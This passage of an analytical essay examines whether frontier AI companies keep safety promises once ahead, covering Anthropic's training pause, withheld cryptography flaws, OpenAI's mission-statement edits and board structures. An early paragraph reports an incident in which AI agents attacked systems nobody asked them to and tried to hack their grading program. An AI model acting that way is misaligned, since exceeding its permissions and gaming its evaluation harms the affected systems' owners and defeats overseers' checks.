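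*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If he is right, Anthropic slowed down in a close race. That would count against the view that competition keeps companies from holding back, unless the delay did Anthropic little harm or its rivals were slowing down too. A commenter on the post claimed that safety problems had delayed OpenAI by about as long that autumn. Another wondered whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs.

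An accident at a rival explains Amodei's call to slow down at least as well as Anthropic's own position does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI progress had become much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the program that was grading them. Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if this had happened to it, and mentioned that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents.

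In November, Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had caused the training delay. The two statements are compatible, since the Hugging Face attack could have changed his general view without triggering this decision. The delay may therefore reflect learning from an accident, which an organization can do whether it is ahead of its competitors or behind them.

Anthropic was also under pressure from people whose approval it wanted. In August, 1,224 employees of frontier companies had signed a letter calling for the ability to slow AI development, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters. Days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. A company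 that recruits people by promising to be careful has to take such criticism seriously, even if it has no rivals.

### How much the delay delays

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of waiting. The group thought its model slightly underestimated the effect. It is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay.

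The 14-day waiting period attracted less attention but could matter more. If Anthropic kept it in place throughout the time AI was taking over AI research, the forecasters expect it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei suggested the law should require 60 to 90 days. Under the same model, that would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. All these figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how AI speeds up research.

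A delay of two or three days could still be useful. Anthropic said it wanted the six weeks mainly to make its models harder to steal and to improve their alignment, meaning how reliably they act as people intend. Better security is worth having even if the dangerous model arrives almost on schedule. But the forecast also makes the delay weaker evidence of sacrifice, because losing only a few days of progress would have cut Anthropic's lead much less than "six weeks" suggests. A company with a smaller lead might have done the same.

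Amodei said Anthropic would postpone training further if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. A longer delay would be better evidence of whether the company will keep its promise to wait when it is clearly ahead, especially if OpenAI or Google released a better model in the meantime.

### Whether an example works better from the front

Amodei argues that a careful company can start a "race to the top", in which others copy its good practices to attract staff and customers. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its practices, he tells them to let the companies they turned down know, and he claims that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He thinks a company has more of this influence when it leads the field, but still has some when it is behind.

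There is some evidence that other organizations follow Anthropic's example. In September, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, and Amodei notes that the White House accord published later that month advocated similar steps for the whole industry. After OpenAI's chief scientist proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promoted the idea. But the Hugging Face incident had given OpenAI other reasons for caution, so Anthropic's example may not have been what persuaded it.

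The argument that leadership makes good practices spread faster also justifies getting ahead, since every new capability that puts Anthropic in front can count as a contribution to safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's strategy induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. If the leading companies' practices are still inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, spreading them does not justify the added racing. He also points out that Amodei's own concession means Anthropic could set an example from second place.

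Amodei may still be right about influence despite this objection. A delay by an obscure company would have attracted little notice, and rivals could have dismissed it as an excuse for falling behind. But we would need to know how much more influence a company gains by being first rather than second, and how much its being first speeds up everyone else, and Amodei estimates neither. Without those estimates, the theory can justify Anthropic slowing down when its example might spread and speeding up when its lead is at risk, so it is hard to say what conduct would count against the theory.

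### The withheld weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) notes that they didn't reveal whether the flaws only weaken the affected standards or break them completely.

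A method that breaks widely used cryptography would give its holder an obvious advantage, because it could expose bank transfers, private messages and state secrets until everyone replaces that cryptography. But two companies found weaknesses independently, which is a strong reason to doubt that either could keep the knowledge to itself for long. In their statement, the companies made the same point more generally, warning that "American labs are not the only research labs".

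Neither company seems to have made a specific public commitment about what to do in this situation. They urged everyone to move to newer standards that don't share these weaknesses, and brought their own move forward to the first half of 2027. The NSA's "nobody but us" rule might have allowed them to leave the flaws open instead. People can protect themselves by switching standards without knowing how an attack works, so the companies could withhold the method and still help defenders.

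Anthropic had recently published other research on theoretical weaknesses in two of the newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Those weaknesses don't threaten any system in practice, and the companies say they are unrelated to the secret ones. Anthropic published the safer finding and withheld the one that affects cryptography in use today, so danger explains its secrecy better than a general wish to hide its successes. The government also helped decide what the public would learn, so its influence is another possible explanation.

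Secrecy still had drawbacks. In the week before the statement, people without reliable information speculated that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from disaster. Anyone responsible for a hospital's or a small company's computers had to decide how urgently to act without knowing which systems were at risk. The US government knew more, and the NSA has kept flaws secret for its own use before, so reporting a flaw to the government first doesn't guarantee that nobody will exploit it before others can defend themselves.

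The companies also withheld the exact dates of their discoveries. Publishing the dates would probably help outsiders more than attackers, though there may be a good security reason not to. The dates would show how long the companies had known before telling the public, and which company was ahead.

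## OpenAI's mission statement and the checks meant to hold such statements in place

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had made a specific promise about flaws in cryptography, so outsiders could not hold them to one. When a company has made a promise, the company's legal form and who can enforce the promise may matter more than the company's technological lead. OpenAI is a good test of this because it has described its mission to the US tax authorities every year since 2016, through several changes in its position.

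### Nine tax returns

Tax officials can use the mission a charity describes on its yearly return to judge whether it still deserves its tax exemption. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the returns for 2016 to 2024 and found five years in which OpenAI had edited the wording. (Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, seems to have counted the six wordings instead of the five changes between them.)

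| Return for | Wording of the mission | OpenAI's position and money at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; help the world build safe AI; "openly share our plans and capabilities" | A small research laboratory living on donations |
| 2018 | Dropped the sentence about sharing | No clear lead; for-profit arm and $1 billion from Microsoft came in 2019 |
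| 2020 | "Humanity as a whole" became "humanity" | GPT-3 put it ahead in language models, and it began selling access |
| 2021 | OpenAI would build and deploy safe AI itself, not help the world build it | Still ahead, and dependent on Microsoft |
| 2022–2023 | Added that its AI "safely benefits humanity" | ChatGPT and probably its widest lead |
| 2024 | Cut to one sentence, without "safely" or the phrase about financial return | Close rivals, and investors who wanted a new structure |

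The year on a tax return doesn't show exactly when OpenAI changed its mission statement. Its return for 2024 came out in November 2025, a month after the company restructured. If the return for 2018 took as long, OpenAI cut the sentence about sharing in 2019, the year it withheld GPT-2 and accepted Microsoft's investment.

Even so, the edits don't match the size of OpenAI's lead over its rivals. It stopped promising to share openly when it was at most months ahead of anyone, added "safely" when it was furthest ahead, and removed the word after rivals had caught up. The edits fit its need for funding better. In late 2024 investors put in $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more ordinary business, and resource dependence theory predicts that an organization in that position will change to suit its investors.

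The phrase about financial return had been doubtful for years. OpenAI repeated it in five tax filings after creating a for-profit arm. The filings technically described only the nonprofit, but by then the nonprofit's work depended on people who wanted a financial return. Removing the phrase probably made the mission statement more accurate.

### What "open" meant in 2016

In January 2016, less than a month after OpenAI was announced, co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in an email that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy for a while because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup" to the email.

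OpenAI published this exchange in March 2024, after Musk had sued it, so it had a motive to choose emails that helped its case. The emails are still strong evidence that the founders adopted a looser reading of "open" before they had any technology worth hiding, in which case the lead they gained later can't have caused that reading. They may have adopted it because they *expected* to get ahead.

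Outsiders could not have known this. Anyone who joined or donated because of OpenAI's founding announcement or its first tax returns relied on a meaning of "open" that the founders privately regarded as temporary.

### Why "safely" disappeared

In *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, interprets the 2024 edit as an explicit signal that OpenAI now puts profits above the safety of its products. Ebrahim notes that the new wording coincided with the move to a profit-seeking structure.

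OpenAI gave a milder explanation when it announced the restructuring. According to Gioino, the company said it had rephrased the mission and planned to achieve it mainly by trying to build safe AGI. It said "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal".

This is partly right. The sentence in the 2024 return, which commits OpenAI to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", comes almost word for word from its Charter of April 2018, so OpenAI didn't write it for the investors of 2024. But the Charter also included several paragraphs about safety, which the tax return lacks. Gioino overstates the change in a different way, by reporting that "safely" had been in every earlier return. The word was in two of them, although all of them mentioned safe AI.

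OpenAI continued to discuss safety outside its mission statement. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) counted words in 424 articles published on OpenAI's website from December 2015 to July 2025. "Safe" and its variants appeared 24 times in 2021, 384 times in 2023 and 687 times in 2024, the year whose tax return omits "safely". Mentions of "risk" rose from 12 in 2021 to 386 in 2024, while "ethics" never appeared more than seven times in a year.

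These are raw totals, and a company that publishes more will use most words more often. Words also change meaning. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, when it usually meant the rule by which a learning program chooses its actions, and 122 times in 2024, when it increasingly referred to governance and rules for users.

Wilfley and colleagues also found that OpenAI's wording varied with its readers. Some form of "ethics" appeared in 17.2 percent of its research publications but only 3.8 percent of its web articles, as we would expect if stated values follow audiences. They conclude that OpenAI engaged in ethics-washing, using ethical language for its reputation without being bound by it. Wilfley and colleagues didn't compare OpenAI's words with its conduct, so their counts can't establish this. The counts do establish that OpenAI wrote about safety more than ever on its website, where the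 words bound it to very little, and removed safety from a document that tax officials can use to judge a charity.

### The restructuring and the board that lost

OpenAI's restructuring is the clearest example of an outside check changing what a leading AI company did. A charity can't freely hand its business to investors, so OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept its plans, however good its models were. In December 2024 it proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business, but it dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with both offices.

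Under the final agreement, reached in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of a new public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider the public as well as shareholders. Microsoft owns 27 percent, and employees and other investors own the rest. The nonprofit gave up nearly three-quarters of the ownership, which Ebrahim describes as giving up nearly three-quarters of its control. However, the Foundation still appoints every director of the business, and its safety committee can halt a release. On safety questions, the directors must consider only the mission, not the company's finances.

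The enforceable language about safety is now in the agreement with the attorneys general, so the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried, interviewed by Gioino (2026) in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, thinks the loss of "safely" from the mission is "not that consequential". Fried is more worried that OpenAI will ask the attorneys general to change the agreement if its terms make selling shares difficult. Ebrahim objects that all but one of the directors sit on both boards, so the Foundation's directors are mostly supervising themselves.

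OpenAI's earlier structure gave the nonprofit even more formal power, and the board used it in November 2023 when it fired Altman, the chief executive, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board took Altman back, and the directors who had worried most about safety lost their seats. OpenAI was then probably as far ahead of its competitors as it has ever been, but the directors had very little power beyond their legal right to decide, because that lead depended on staff who could leave and on computers that belonged to Microsoft.

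Fried and co-author Idan Reiter compare this with Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it accepted an independent board that could overrule it on the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever gave the partner permanent rights to sell there, which the board had tried to prevent. Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have ever had such guardians, including Anthropic, so two failures don't prove much. In both cases, though, the guardians provoked people who could hurt the company more than the guardians could.

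### Musk's lawsuit

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, later founded its rival xAI, and sued in 2024. He claimed that OpenAI's leaders had broken a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit into a business. He asked the court to order $150 billion returned to charity and to undo the for-profit structure.

In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors in Oakland took less than two hours to reject Musk's claims against OpenAI. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that they found he had missed the three-year deadline for suing, and that the judge agreed. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Because the jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, they never considered whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026).

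A deadline like this is a particular problem when an organization changes gradually. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, removed the last of the old wording from its 2024 return and restructured in 2025. The first step may not give someone enough grounds to sue, and the deadline may have passed by the time the change is obvious.

### Who can overrule Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and has never been a charity, so it had to design its own safeguard for its mission. The company described the arrangement to investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, filed on 26 October 2026.

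Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one special share that lets it elect a majority of the board, currently four of seven directors. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a second special share, which carries 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote, enough to choose the other three directors. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders keep this vote even if they give away nearly all their stock, and lose it only when fewer than three of them have remained in that company for 90 days.

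Outside investors have very little say at Anthropic. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon and Google own 14.6 and 13.4 percent of the company, but their shares carry no general vote. That should protect the mission from shareholders who want more profit, but it doesn't make Anthropic independent. The company has promised to spend roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing, and some of its suppliers also control when it can draw on their financing. Zinner notes that there is no evidence that a supplier has used these rights to pressure Anthropic.

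Whether anyone can remove the trust matters as much as what it can do. Before the share sale, a large enough majority of investors could end it. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* treated a power like this as a reason to doubt the trust, while Fried thought it made the arrangement workable because trustees who fear removal won't go too far. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the October filing that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. If so, it is better protected against outsiders than against the people who would be running the company after a breakthrough. OpenAI's staff sided overwhelmingly with their chief executive in 2023, and Anthropic's might do the same.

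There is no public case of the trust blocking anything. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), it has no authority over strategy or daily management, so it has to work mainly through the directors it picks. Anthropic must also warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. But *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted in early October that one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since May. That left three directors on each side, with the chief executive able to break ties, so the trust's directors could not win a vote on their own.

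Anthropic's policy also required the board to consult the trust before approving the February 2026 rewrite that dropped the pledge to pause. The trustees either accepted the change or raised objections that made no difference.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators with employee-like access could catch a reinterpretation that no comparison of documents would reveal, such as a decision that internal use of a model doesn't count. Anthropic has promised this kind of access. Mowshowitz infers from the October filing that it is the only part of Amodei's plan for slowing down that the company would carry out without the rest of the industry. (Anthropic then delayed its next model on its own a month later, so it did more than its investors had reason to expect.)

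Nobody outside Anthropic can enforce the promise, and evaluators can't stop a release. They can publish the findings the company lets them disclose, or leave in protest. They also depend on the company for access, much as New York's garages depended on drivers who wanted their cars to pass. A law guaranteeing access would remove much of that problem. Evaluators have questioned Anthropic's reasoning in public, but none is known to have stopped a model so far.

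### California's demand for reasons

California's attorney general, whom no company can fire, enforces the state's rule that companies must justify material changes to a safety framework. But the maximum fine is $1 million, and Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $16.8 billion. Bad publicity would probably cost the company more than the fine.

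The rule also allows a company to weaken its framework. To drop a promise, the company can publish a new version with a reason, and the law then holds it to that version. Unannounced changes did not become rarer after the law took effect, and there is no publicly known case of a company withdrawing a revision because of it. The duty to give a reason may still be useful in a later dispute, because it creates a dated record of the company's stated reasons.

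### Promising before the advantage arrives

If organizations find it hard to keep promises once they are ahead, they could bind themselves earlier. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a legal commitment to give away a substantial part of any future profits that are extremely large relative to world economic output. One percent of that output is more than $1 trillion a year, far more than any company has ever earned, so signing would cost nothing for now.

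The proposal is attractive because companies would commit before any of them has a windfall. Suppose a company has a 1 percent chance of a windfall and promises to give away $300 billion if it gets one. The promise has an expected cost of $3 billion today, and less if the payment is decades away. Once the company has the windfall, the promise costs the full $300 billion. While nobody knows who will get one, every company also has some reason to want the others to sign. A court can also measure profits much more easily than it can judge whether a company has paused for long enough.

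A company rich enough to owe the money might also be strong enough to avoid paying it. It could move profits to another firm, lobby for a change in the law or renegotiate with a recipient that depends on it. Britain had signed agreements with the United States about the atomic bomb, but had no court where it could enforce them when the Americans stopped cooperating.

OpenAI has already tried something similar. Its for-profit arm capped what investors could earn, at 100 times the original investment in Microsoft's case, so that anything beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI removed the cap in its restructuring, long before any investor came close to reaching it. It did so because it needed money and the people offering it wanted no cap, not because it had become too powerful to restrain. An early promise can therefore fail before the advantage arrives, unless someone who benefits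 from the promise has to agree to any change.

Handing over assets in advance is harder to reverse than promising future profits. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic has put about 5 percent of its stock into a Public Benefit Fund. That stock was worth about $75 billion at the closing price on 20 November. The fund will grow with the company, and no one will have to collect promised profits from it. But the fund is Anthropic's own, and an independent recipient would be better able to object if the company later decided to change what the money was for.
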